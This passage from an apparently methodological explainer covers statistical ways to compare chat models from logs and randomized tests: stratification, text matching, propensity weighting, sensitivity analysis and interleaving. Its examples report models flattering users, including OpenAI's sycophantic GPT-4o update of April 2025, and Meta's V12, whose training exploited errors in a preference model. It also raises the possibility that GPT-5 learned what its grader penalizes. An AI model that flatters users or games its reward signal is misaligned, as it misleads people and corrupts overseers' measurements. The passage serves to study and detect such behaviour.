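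Users may also choose a persona in response to the model. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more controls for warmth and enthusiasm after hearing from people who missed GPT-4o, so someone who finds a new model cold can now turn the warmth up. If many users do that, matching on the warmth setting removes part of the effect that switching models had on their conversations. The default personality can also change while the model name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on January 22, 2026, by changing its system prompt.

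The right treatment of each difference depends on whether the analyst is comparing the models alone or the deployed systems:

| What differs | Models alone | Deployed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their opening requests | Balance | Balance |
| System prompt, tools and default effort | Hold fixed | Count as part of the system |
| A persona the user already had | Hold fixed | Balance |
| A persona the user changed because of the model | Hold fixed | Count as part of the effect |
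| A temporary fault | Leave out the affected requests | Count if the estimand covers those dates |

### Stratification and standardization

Suppose that A really does flatter more than B. It flatters in 12% of emotional conversations against B's 8%, and both flatter in 1% of coding conversations. The traffic is the same as in the opening section, with 1,000 conversations per model:

| | Emotional | Coding | Raw rate |
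|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 600 (12%) | 4 of 400 (1%) | 7.6% |
| Model B | 16 of 200 (8%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 2.4% |

The raw gap is 5.2 points. Stratification divides the conversations into groups, or strata, by features that the log recorded before the model answered, and compares the models within each. Here it finds gaps of 4 points and 0. Standardization then averages those gaps with one set of weights for both models:

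$$\hat\Delta = \sum_c w(c)\,\big[\hat r_A(c) - \hat r_B(c)\big]$$

The weight $w(c)$ is the share of stratum *c* in the population the analyst cares about. Emotional conversations make up 800 of the 2,000 in the pooled traffic, or 40%, so the standardized rates are 5.4% for A and 3.8% for B. The gap is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6 points. The remaining 3.6 points of the raw gap came from the different mixes of conversations A and B received.

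Other weights give other answers, and all of them are correct for their own population:

| Population | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's traffic | 7.6% | 5.2% | 2.4 points |
| B's traffic | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.8 points |
| Pooled traffic | 5.4% | 3.8% | 1.6 points |

A company deciding whether to move A's users to B needs the first row. The claim that A flatters 1.6 points more is incomplete without the traffic mix.

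Standardization can also reveal that the log is too small. If the conversations are independent, the variance of the standardized gap is

$$\sum_c w(c)^2\left[\frac{r_A(c)(1-r_A(c))}{n_A(c)} + \frac{r_B(c)(1-r_B(c))}{n_B(c)}\right]$$

where $n_m(c)$ is the number of model *m*'s conversations in the stratum. The standard error is 1.0 point, and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 3.6. So the raw gap is overwhelmingly significant, while the part due to the models could be zero. With 10,000 conversations per model, the interval would run from about 1.0 to 2.2.

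Two topics are too coarse for real traffic, as the differences within "personal guidance" showed. But dividing traffic by twenty topics, five languages, four surfaces and twelve months produces 4,800 strata, many with conversations from only one model. Analysts therefore either search for similar individual conversations or combine all the recorded features into a single number.

### Matching on the text

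An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Analysts usually measure the similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

To compare two models by matching on embeddings, an analyst would:

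1. Divide the log into exact blocks by features that must agree, such as surface, language, month and persona.
2. Embed everything the user had written before the first response, along with any system prompt and memory that the log contains.
3. Pair each of A's conversations with the most similar one of B's in the same block.
4. Drop pairs below a similarity threshold, and read a sample of the rest.
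5. Check that the paired groups agree on the other recorded features.
6. Subtract B's behavior rate from A's across the pairs, and report how many of A's conversations found a partner.

For step 5, analysts often use the standardized mean difference, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread within them:

$$\mathrm{SMD} = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/2}}$$

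In the example, the SMD for topic is 0.89 before adjustment. A common rule of thumb is that an SMD should be below 0.1. *AI Psychosis* (2026) checks its matching this way when it compares chatbot users who use delusion-related language with similar users who do not.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used text matching on real chat logs to study whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message. The study compared conversations where a model refused with conversations where the same model complied, but comparing two models would require the same calculations. Kireyev described each opening message by an embedding of 1,024 numbers and a score for how risky the message was.

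Matching on the risk score alone paired some unrelated messages. It matched a request for Python code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve because both scored about 0.012, although their cosine similarity was only 0.28. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 excludes that pair and keeps much closer ones, including identical messages that the model refused once and answered once. But for Vicuna-13b, an early open chat model, this requirement left only 61 pairs from 537 refusals. An estimate from those pairs describes the kinds of message that had near-duplicates, such as templates that many people copied, and may not hold for the rest.

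The effect of adjustment is clearest for Koala-13b, another early open model. Users sent another message 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after other responses. Matching on risk reduced the gap to 16.0 points, and matching on content as well reduced it to 10.6. Kireyev's preferred method, which combines weighting with a statistical prediction of each outcome, gave 3.1 points, with an interval that included zero. Most of the raw gap apparently arose because users whose prompts drew refusals were less likely to continue anyway. The preferred method and content matching agreed closely on most models, with a median difference of 1.2 points, but they differed by 7.5 points for Koala, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size.

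### Propensity weighting

Propensity weighting keeps all the conversations but weights some more heavily than others. The analyst first estimates the propensity $e(x)$, the probability that a conversation with recorded features *x* goes to model A, usually with a logistic regression or a more flexible classifier. Each of A's conversations then gets the weight $1/e(x)$, and each of B's gets $1/(1-e(x))$. A conversation that was unlikely to go to its model gets a larger weight because it represents similar conversations that went to the other model.

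With the opening section's propensities of 75% for emotional conversations and one third for coding, the example gives:

| | Weight | Flattering conversations, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| A, emotional | 1/0.75 = 1.33 | 72 × 1.33 = 96 |
| A, coding | 1/0.333 = 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| B, emotional | 1/0.25 = 4 | 16 × 4 = 64 |
| B, coding | 1/0.667 = 1.5 | 8 × 1.5 = 12 |

Each model's weighted conversations add up to 2,000, so the rates are 108/2,000 = 5.4% for A and 76/2,000 = 3.8% for B, the same as with standardization. The two methods always agree when the strata are the only features. Weighting becomes useful when *x* contains hundreds of features and no two conversations match on all of them. To estimate how B would have behaved on A's traffic, the analyst leaves A's conversations unweighted and gives each of B's the weight $e(x)/(1-e(x))$. Each of B's emotional conversations then counts three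 times and each of its coding conversations counts as half, which gives the 5.2% in the earlier table.

A propensity model is meant to balance the features that affect the behavior, so the analyst should recompute the standardized mean differences after weighting. The model does not have to predict the choice of model well. If it predicts almost perfectly, the two logs barely overlap and some weights become enormous. *AI Psychosis* groups users with similar propensities into strata and compares within each stratum, a compromise that is less sensitive to extreme weights.

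### Where the two logs barely overlap

Thin overlap is more dangerous than a complete lack of overlap, as for GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, because the software still returns a number and the problem is less obvious. In Kireyev's data, Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and the estimated probability of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of the prompts, so few comparable conversations without a refusal remained. The raw gap in continued conversation was about −16 points, and the adjusted estimate was −24.5 (interval −36.1 to −12.9). Dropping every conversation with a propensity outside 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate to −18.0. Kireyev attributes the larger figure to extrapolation and excludes this model from the main results. Such trimming is usually sensible, but it limits the estimate to contexts where the model could plausibly have either refused or not, and the analyst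 should report what share of the traffic those contexts make up.

### What the embedding and the log leave out

Matching on text works only if the representation keeps everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) assumes that the text captures all the confounding, and looks for a shorter representation that preserves the relevant part. A general-purpose embedding isn't guaranteed to preserve that part. It may place a sincere request close to a known trick for evading safety rules because they share a subject, even though a model would respond to them differently. Kireyev lists such tricks and features of writing style among the things an embedding is likely to miss. In a study of flattery, an embedding would have the same weakness if it captured "advice about my sister" but missed how badly the user wants agreement.

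*Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) considers a confounding trait that the analyst can observe only through what a person wrote. Matching on a propensity estimated from the text is then biased in general, because the method needs the propensity given the trait itself. In a programming example from Jin and Syrgkanis, the difficulty of a code repository, or the developer's familiarity with it, may affect both which assistant the developer uses and whether its fix works. If the log records neither, a larger log does not remove the bias. Randomly assigned defaults would break the link between these factors and the choice of assistant, as would a small randomized experiment combined with replay.

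Comparing the same person's conversations with both models removes stable traits such as a taste for praise. But people often switch models because the first response disappointed them, so the first conversation affects the second. A similar problem arose in Kireyev's GPT-3.5-turbo data, where refusals seemed to make users 8.2 points more likely to continue. Many of the matched pairs came from one person who had submitted the same prompt repeatedly. When Kireyev paired only different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3.

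### Matching on turns that the model influenced

Matching on features from later in a conversation is a problem because, although they describe it in more detail, they depend partly on how the user responds to the chatbot. Fresh and Shin (2026) illustrate this in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* with an imagined experiment in which a chatbot is rude to a therapist and to an internet troll. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so the finished conversations differ in rudeness even though both users were assigned the same chatbot.

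A small example shows how this can reverse a comparison. Half of users are stubborn and half are mild. Model A is blunt, so all the stubborn users and half of the mild ones push back. Model B is gentler, so only the stubborn users push back. Both models flatter 24% of stubborn users who push back, 12% of mild users who push back, and 6% of users who don't push back.

- Over whole conversations, A flatters 16.5% of users and B flatters 15%.
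- Among conversations with pushback, A flatters 20% and B flatters 24%.
- Among conversations without pushback, both flatter 6%.

Switching a random user from B to A would increase flattery, but matching on pushback makes B look worse. The match leaves out the extra pushback that A provokes, and it compares a mix of stubborn and mild users of A with only stubborn users of B.

For a whole-conversation estimand, the analyst should match only on what came before the model's first response. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), which studies how users react when a model asks curious questions, mostly follows the equivalent rule. It matches exactly on model family and topic, then on features such as the length of the user's previous message. But it also matches on the total length of the conversation, which a good question might increase. The paper describes its results as adjusted associations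 rather than causal effects.

For the next-response estimand, two prefixes should agree on all earlier turns, including the model's. Almost no such pairs exist after a few turns.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Since no log can prove that it recorded every confounder, a sensitivity analysis asks how strong a missing one would have to be to explain the result. The simplest version needs only multiplication. Suppose that some emotional conversations come from users seeking validation, which the log does not record. They make up a share *a* of A's emotional conversations and *b* of B's. If both models flatter these users at rate *h* and everyone else at rate *l*, the false gap is

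$$(a-b)(h-l)$$

With *h* = 20% and *l* = 5%, validation seekers would have to make up about 47% of A's emotional conversations and 20% of B's to create the whole 4-point gap. Seeking validation would have to multiply the odds of having chosen A by 3.5. For topic, a confounder that the log records, the factor is 6, because the odds that a conversation went to A are 3 to 1 for emotional conversations and 1 to 2 for coding. A hidden motive could therefore account for the whole gap even if it were less strongly linked to model choice than topic is.

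Rosenbaum's method does not require a guess at *h* and *l*. It supposes that two conversations that look alike could differ in their odds of having gone to A by up to a factor Γ. Take 5,000 matched pairs of emotional conversations, in which A flatters 600 times and B 400. Both flatter in 48 pairs, which leaves 552 pairs where only A does and 352 where only B does. If the models were equal and the matching perfect, each of these 904 pairs would be a coin flip. With a hidden confounder, the chance that the flattering response is A's could be as high as

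$$\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

The analyst raises Γ until a count of 552 or more out of 904 would no longer be surprising at the 5% level, which happens at about Γ = 1.4. If the ratio stayed the same, more data could raise this value only to about 1.57 (552/352), because a confounder of that strength could produce the same ratio in a log of any size. Both values are lower than the 3.5 above because the method assumes the worst case, in which the hidden trait almost completely determines whether the response flatters.

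Kireyev treats a threshold of 3 or more as strong and one below 1.5 as only suggestive. Six of the 13 main estimates reached 3 under at least one kind of matching, with a maximum of 6.34. But a high threshold does not show that the confounder is absent. For GPT-4o-mini on ordinary traffic, matching on risk alone gave an effect of −13.1 points with a threshold of 4.94, which counts as strong. Kireyev's preferred method, which accounts for the topic of the prompts, gave an estimate of −1.0 points with an interval that included zero.

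## Randomized A/B tests of chat models

An A/B test randomly assigns people or conversations to two groups (arms), gives each arm a different model, and compares the results. Unlike matching and weighting, which can balance only logged variables, random assignment also balances unlogged ones, such as a user's taste for praise, because it doesn't depend on anything the user brings to the conversation.

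Let $Z$ be the assigned model. If everyone uses the assigned model, then

$$E[Y \mid Z=A] - E[Y \mid Z=B] = E[Y(A)] - E[Y(B)]$$

The left side contains only outcomes the analyst can observe, and the right side is the difference between the models on one population. In the earlier flattery example, users chose A for 600 of the 800 emotional conversations and B for the other 200. A random split of the same 2,000 conversations would send 400 to each, give or take 11. It would also divide the validation seekers about evenly, even though the analyst can't identify them from the logs. Some imbalance remains by chance, and the ordinary uncertainty interval accounts for it.

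### Setting up the arms

The analyst decides which users to include using only facts that the assigned model cannot influence. Many assigned users never open a chat during the test, and leaving them out reduces noise. This is safe if both arms look the same until the user writes something. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which tested AI shopping assistants on 100 websites, used the same chat window and opening greeting in every arm, so the model could not affect a visitor's decision to reply. Leaving out people who quit after one response could bias the comparison, because the model's response may have influenced their decision to quit.

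Eligibility also determines whether the test covers new users, existing users or both. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 chatbot users and found that people settled into ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions, then began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Existing users, unlike new ones, may therefore spend the first days of a test adjusting old habits to the new model.

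The arms have to run at the same time, because the users change even when the models do not. An early example comes from the summer of 2017, when Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, tested their entry for a university competition on Amazon's Alexa. Their bot generated candidate replies with 22 small models and templates, and the test compared rules for choosing among the candidates. The system picked a rule at random at the start of each conversation, and all the rules in a test ran simultaneously. The team discarded scores from people who had already rated the bot, since an earlier experience could influence the next score. Two of the rules, Q-learning AMT and Off-policy REINFORCE, appeared in all three tests, with these average scores out of 5:

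| Dates in 2017 | Q-learning AMT | Off-policy REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to August 6 | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| August 6 to 15 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.12 |
| August 15 to 21 | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |

Q-learning AMT's score fell 0.23 points between the first two periods, almost as much as its lead over the other rule in the first period. The team had made only minor changes to the bot, but the school holidays were ending and more users had tried rival bots. Comparing one rule's July score with another's August score would have mixed the effect of the rules with the effect of these changes. The first test also compared six rules, and the highest of six noisy scores tends to be too high. The average of the three differences, weighted by precision, is −0.01 points, with an interval from −0.14 to +0.11, so the tests together don't show that either rule is better.

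The same problem affects newer products. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the number of messages per Bing Copilot conversation rose about 1.5 times during six months of 2024. Changes like this came mainly from new users who differed from earlier ones. A before-and-after comparison of two models could have credited the second model with the longer conversations.

A comparison of the models alone also requires everything around them to stay the same. *Selling in the Wild* used the same system prompt template, tools, product data and output filter in every arm. Response speed should match too, though it is easy to overlook. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) found in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that one second of artificial delay shortened conversations by 3% and two seconds by 6%. A slower model can therefore look less engaging even if users like its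 responses equally well. In a comparison of deployed systems, the delay should count because it is part of what users get.

### Checking the arms and grading the transcripts

Before looking at any behavior, the analyst checks that the arm sizes match the plan. A significant difference, known as a sample ratio mismatch, suggests that the arms no longer contain comparable people. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists faulty assignment and lost records among the causes. For a planned equal split, the test statistic is

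$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

If a test is meant to split users equally, arms of 50,000 and 49,000 users give a chi-squared statistic of 10.1, and chance would produce a value at least that large in only about one in 650 tests. The missing 2% could matter a great deal, for example if model B's longest sessions crashed before the software saved them and B's arm lost its heaviest users. The check has to count the units that the test assigned, usually users. The number of conversations can differ even when assignment worked correctly, because a model can change how often people come back.

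*Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends repeating the check when the system allocates users, when their devices load the new settings, and when the users reach the changed feature. An A/A test, which compares two groups that receive the same treatment, can find other faults. *Selling in the Wild* ran one on each of its 100 sites, and 98 passed. Two failures are fewer than the about five expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

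The analyst then samples transcripts from both arms, hides the assignment from the grader, and estimates the grader's error rates separately for each model. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) randomly assigned users to two versions of an assistant, with 1,328 and 1,346 users per arm, and measured how often responses offered to connect the user to a human. Over a wider period, the new version reduced such offers in English from 9.43% of responses to 2.03%. Actual transfers to a human barely changed in the small test, from 8.56% to 8.20%, so the new version apparently cut unnecessary offers. The share of problems that users solved without human help rose by 5.1 points, with an interval from −2 to +12. The test was large enough to measure how often the assistant made these offers, but too small to establish whether the new version helped users solve more problems on their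 own.

To estimate how many people encounter a behavior, the analyst should sample users rather than responses, especially because the model may affect who becomes a heavy user.

### Assigning responses, conversations, users or workspaces

A test can assign models at random by response, conversation, user or workspace (such as a company's shared account). The choice of unit is a trade-off between carry-over, precision and disruption. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) describes carry-over as the delayed effect of a policy on later outcomes, and notes that traditional A/B methods typically assume there is none. In chat, one model can affect later conversations through saved memory, files, and the user's habits and expectations.

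| Unit | Carry-over between models | Precision for a given number of conversations | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Later responses build on text from both models | Highest | The style may change within a conversation |
| Conversation | Memory and habits pass between conversations | High | The model may change from one conversation to the next |
| User | Only through shared work or contact between users | Lower | Little after the first change |
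| Workspace | Little, even between colleagues | Lowest | Little, and colleagues have the same model |

Randomly assigning a model to each response fits the next-response estimand. Fresh and Shin describe such a design, in which the probability of each option can depend on the conversation so far. They note that the result applies only to the points in a conversation where randomization took place. Earlier turns may come from both models, so those points may also differ from the ones either model would reach alone.

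When a test assigns models at random to conversations rather than users, the same person can use both models. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) used this design in two- to three-week tests of coding agents. Each conversation kept its assigned version if the user reopened it. Swapping the language model affected user ratings more than the changes to the surrounding software did.

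Carry-over between conversations can change the result even if assignment is random. Suppose B raises the chance of flattery in the current conversation by 2 percentage points. A previous conversation with B adds another 1 point, whichever model answers now, perhaps because B saved the user's flattering self-description to memory. If the test assigns models by conversation, half the conversations in each arm follow one with B, so the extra point cancels and the measured gap is 2 points. If it assigns them by user, every conversation in B's arm after each user's first follows one with B, and the gap is 3 points. The larger figure is the relevant one for a company that plans to give everyone B. Switching memory off would reduce the discrepancy, but the test would then evaluate a different product.

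Users are therefore the natural unit of randomization when the estimand concerns whole conversations or the deployed system, although clustering conversations by user can roughly double the number needed, as in the earlier example.

Software usually assigns users by formula instead of storing a random assignment for each one. *Selling in the Wild* combined each visitor's identifier with a code for the site and hashed the result into a number that determined the arm. The same identifier always produces the same number, so returning visitors kept the same model. But a person with two devices may have two identifiers and could end up in both arms.

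Randomizing by workspace is better than randomizing by user when colleagues share prompts, files or conversations with the model. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) compared assigning individuals with assigning clusters of connected users, using one feature that encouraged sharing. The effect on whether users came back was largely indistinguishable from noise under individual assignment but clearly positive under cluster assignment. Spillover can hide an effect because people in the control arm receive some of the treatment through their contacts. However, randomizing by workspace greatly reduces precision. With 1,000 conversations per workspace and a correlation of 0.01 between conversations in the same workspace, a test needs 11 times as many conversations as it would if they were independent.

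### When people do not use the assigned model

Users may pick a different model from the menu after the test assigns one, and the software can also override the assignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a smaller model takes over once a user reaches a usage limit, which presumably affects heavy users most.

Suppose that 70% of the arm assigned to B and 10% of the arm assigned to A use model B. In this invented population, there are three types of user:

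| Type of user | Share | Flattery rate with A | Flattery rate with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 30% | 3% | |
| Uses the assigned model | 60% | 4% | 6% |
| Always uses B | 10% | | 15% |

The analyst cannot tell which type a given user is. With two arms of equal size, comparing everyone who used B with everyone who used A gives 8.25% for B and 3.5% for A, a gap of 4.75 points. Dropping the people who overrode their assignment gives 7.3% and 3.7%, a gap of 3.6 points. Both comparisons exaggerate the effect because users who insist on B encounter much more flattery than others, which brings back the confounding that random assignment removed.

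Analysis by assignment, or intention to treat, counts all users in the arm they were assigned to, whichever model they used. The rates are 6.0% in B's arm and 4.8% in A's, a difference of 1.2 points. This difference is a valid estimate of the effect of assigning B, but it is smaller than the effect of using B because assignment changed the model for only 60% of users. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* recommends the same analysis for users whose devices never activated the assigned version.

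The instrumental-variable estimate corrects for this by dividing the difference in behavior by the difference in use:

$$\frac{R_{Z=B} - R_{Z=A}}{P(\text{uses B} \mid Z=B) - P(\text{uses B} \mid Z=A)} = \frac{1.2}{0.7 - 0.1} = 2 \text{ points}$$

People who always use A, or always use B, contribute nothing to the numerator, because assignment does not change their model. The whole difference of 1.2 points comes from the other 60%, so it must average 2 points among them. This reasoning depends on five assumptions:

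- Assignment is random.
- Assignment changes how many people use B.
- Assignment affects the behavior only by changing which model people use.
- Nobody does the opposite of the assignment, using B only when assigned A.
- One user's assignment does not affect another user's conversations.

Chat products can easily violate the third assumption. A user might try B for a day and return to A with memories that B wrote. The analyst would count this person as a user of A, although the assignment had changed A's context. If people split their messages between the models, the analyst also has to define "uses B", for instance as having B answer the first message of a conversation.

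Dividing by 0.6 also widens the interval. If the interval for the 1.2 points runs from 0.4 to 2.0, the interval for the 2 points runs from about 0.7 to 3.3. If assignment changed the model for only 5% of users, dividing by 0.05 would multiply any error in the measured difference by 20.

Which figure a company needs depends on its plans. If it makes B the default and keeps A in the menu, the 1.2-point figure is the likely change in the overall rate, as long as people keep switching as they did in the test. If it removes A, neither figure is enough, because the test provides no data on how B behaves with the 30% who avoided it.

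### Measuring engagement at Chai and Meta

Irvine and colleagues ran their tests on Chai, an app for talking with fictional characters, using GPT-J, a model that is tiny by current standards. They left the chat model unchanged and added a second model that chose the best of four candidate responses. Short tests compared random groups of users for about 12 hours. Longer ones followed new users in groups of at least 10,000 for 30 days, with each group keeping the same system. One 30-day test compared three ways of training the selecting model with no selection at all:

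| What the selecting model learned to predict | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations retained the fewest additional users. A team that measured only conversation length would have chosen it. The effect on retention also grew throughout the 30 days, so a one-week test would have shown a smaller benefit.

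Meta used larger but shorter tests for the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe eight model versions released between August 2024 and March 2025. For each, they randomly assigned users to the new version or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm, and measured engagement for seven days. If $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 when user *i* engages in period *d* and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ is the user's total engagement, the two measures are

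$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} Y_{i,d} \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

where *n* is the number of users in the arm and *D* is the set of periods. The changes relative to the current version, with 95% intervals, were:

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) |
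| V9 | 1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| V10 | 2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
| V11 | 4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
| V12 | 0.1% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | 2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| V14 | 8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| V15 | 0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

The paper reports that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. This holds for each measure separately, but only six versions had positive estimates on both measures, and only four had both intervals above zero.

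Depth has the denominator problem described earlier, because the model can influence who engages at all. Suppose 500 users in the control arm send an average of 20 messages. If a worse model drives away 100 of them who would have sent only two messages each, the remaining 400 average 24.5. Depth rises by 22.5%, although nobody writes more and the total number of messages falls by 2%. This effect probably does not explain the large gains for V11, V13 and V14, since breadth rose as well. Dividing total engagement by all assigned users would show whether it does.

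Not all of the lifts come from the language model alone. V9 introduced pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues attribute a 1.7% gain in breadth over a text-only version to that feature. In V10, the model began to add pictures without being asked. The lifts are valid estimates for the deployed system, but comparing the models' writing would have required the same picture features in both arms.

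V12 shows why Meta ran live tests. Before release, a model trained to predict preferences had scored V12's responses above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, the highest share of any version. Depth then fell in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the preference model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test detects differences only in the metrics it records. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had first tested the update on a small share of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such tests looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses, and patterns of use. The results suggested people liked the new version. Some expert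 testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the random assignment was faulty. The test may have estimated the effect on ratings correctly, and adding users would only have made that estimate more precise. Ratings were also an especially poor check on this update because its training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes this reward helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Nie and colleagues noticed a related bias at Meta, where users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. OpenAI also says in *Sycophancy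 in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

The testers' unease was a good reason to grade a random sample of responses from each arm for flattery, which could have exposed the difference before the release. A company that keeps the transcripts can also do this after the test has ended, because random assignment makes the arms comparable for every behavior, including those nobody had thought to measure.

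OpenAI measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could provoke bad responses, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The similar results make a large improvement likely. However, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward. If the same grader judged the A/B test, part of the fall could come from GPT-5 learning what that grader penalizes.

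### Users adapt to their model

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but users in different arms soon begin to write different messages. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with image generators. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which, and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. People with the standard version of DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users did, and the gap widened with each attempt.

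DALL-E 3 users also produced images closer to the target than DALL-E 2 users did, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which improved similarity by 0.0084. The better model therefore accounted for about half of the gain and the different prompts for the other half, a split that an ordinary A/B test would not have shown. The DALL-E 3 users' longer prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so users had adapted to a capability that only DALL-E 3 had.

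Adaptation may be weaker in everyday chat, because these participants had one short session and could win a bonus for good results. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the complexity of individual Copilot users' messages rose by only 6% to 10%, although that study did not test a switch between models. Even small changes in what users send can affect how often a rare behavior appears. If B seldom praises weak poems, people who want praise may stop showing it their poems, and B's flattery rate then falls further because B has fewer occasions to flatter.

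An A/B test that assigns users to models estimates the effect of the whole interaction, including how each model changes what people ask. Only the first response after assignment is unaffected by these changes, because users have not yet reacted to the model. Comparing first responses between the arms estimates how the models differ on the same kinds of context. Comparing all responses also includes the effects of users adapting to the model and of each model's own earlier text. An analyst can report both estimates, but there are far fewer first responses, and they contain none of the flattery that develops only in long conversations.

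## Interleaving and side-by-side comparisons

In an A/B test, each person uses only one model, so differences between people add noise. Some users ask for praise in every conversation and others never do, and a test needs many users before these differences average out. Search engineers had the same problem with clicks and developed interleaving, which needs fewer users. It merges the results of two ranking systems into one list and credits each click to the system that supplied the result. Every user sees results from both systems at once and so serves as their own control.

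### Team-draft interleaving

The most widely used version works like two captains picking teams for a friendly match. According to Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski (2015), in *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons*, the steps are:

1. If both rankings begin with the same results, put those in the list without assigning them to a team.
2. In each round, flip a coin to decide which ranking picks first.
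3. Let each ranking add its highest result that is not yet in the list. That result joins the ranking's team.
4. Count each click for the team of the clicked result. The ranking with more clicks over all searches wins.

Suppose that ranking A is *a, b, c, d, e* and ranking B is *b, c, a, f, g*. One possible draft is:

| Round | Coin flip | Picks | List so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first | *a* for A, *b* for B | *a, b* |
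| 2 | B first | *c* for B, *d* for A | *a, b, c, d* |
| 3 | A first | *e* for A, *f* for B | *a, b, c, d, e, f* |

A user who clicks *c* and *f* gives B two points and A none. A user who clicks at random favors neither ranking on average, because both supply the same number of results and are equally likely to get the higher position.

Result *c* would have joined team A if A had won the second flip. Clicks on it therefore cancel out over many searches, but they add noise. These two rankings come from *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which avoids this noise by leaving a result without a team whenever it is the next available choice of both rankings. Its method also flips the coin only once per search. If A wins that flip, the combined list is *a* (A), *b* (B), *c* (no team), *d* (A), *f* (B).

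Interleaving needs far less traffic than an A/B test. Schuth and colleagues examined 38 pairs of rankings that a commercial search engine had compared using both methods during 2014. They calculated from the observed effects that an A/B test needed between 10 million and 100 million queries to reach 80% power, while team-draft interleaving needed between 100,000 and 1 million. They also cite an earlier comparison of five pairs in which A/B tests needed 145 times as much data. At Airbnb, Zhang and colleagues measured a 50-fold difference, and *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, from Amazon, reports differences of 10- to 100-fold in the research literature.

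Interleaving needs less data than an A/B test mostly because it removes differences between people, much as pairing two models on the same contexts does. In an A/B test, a person who clicks on everything raises the total of whichever arm they are assigned to, but in an interleaved list their clicks are credited to both rankers and nearly cancel.

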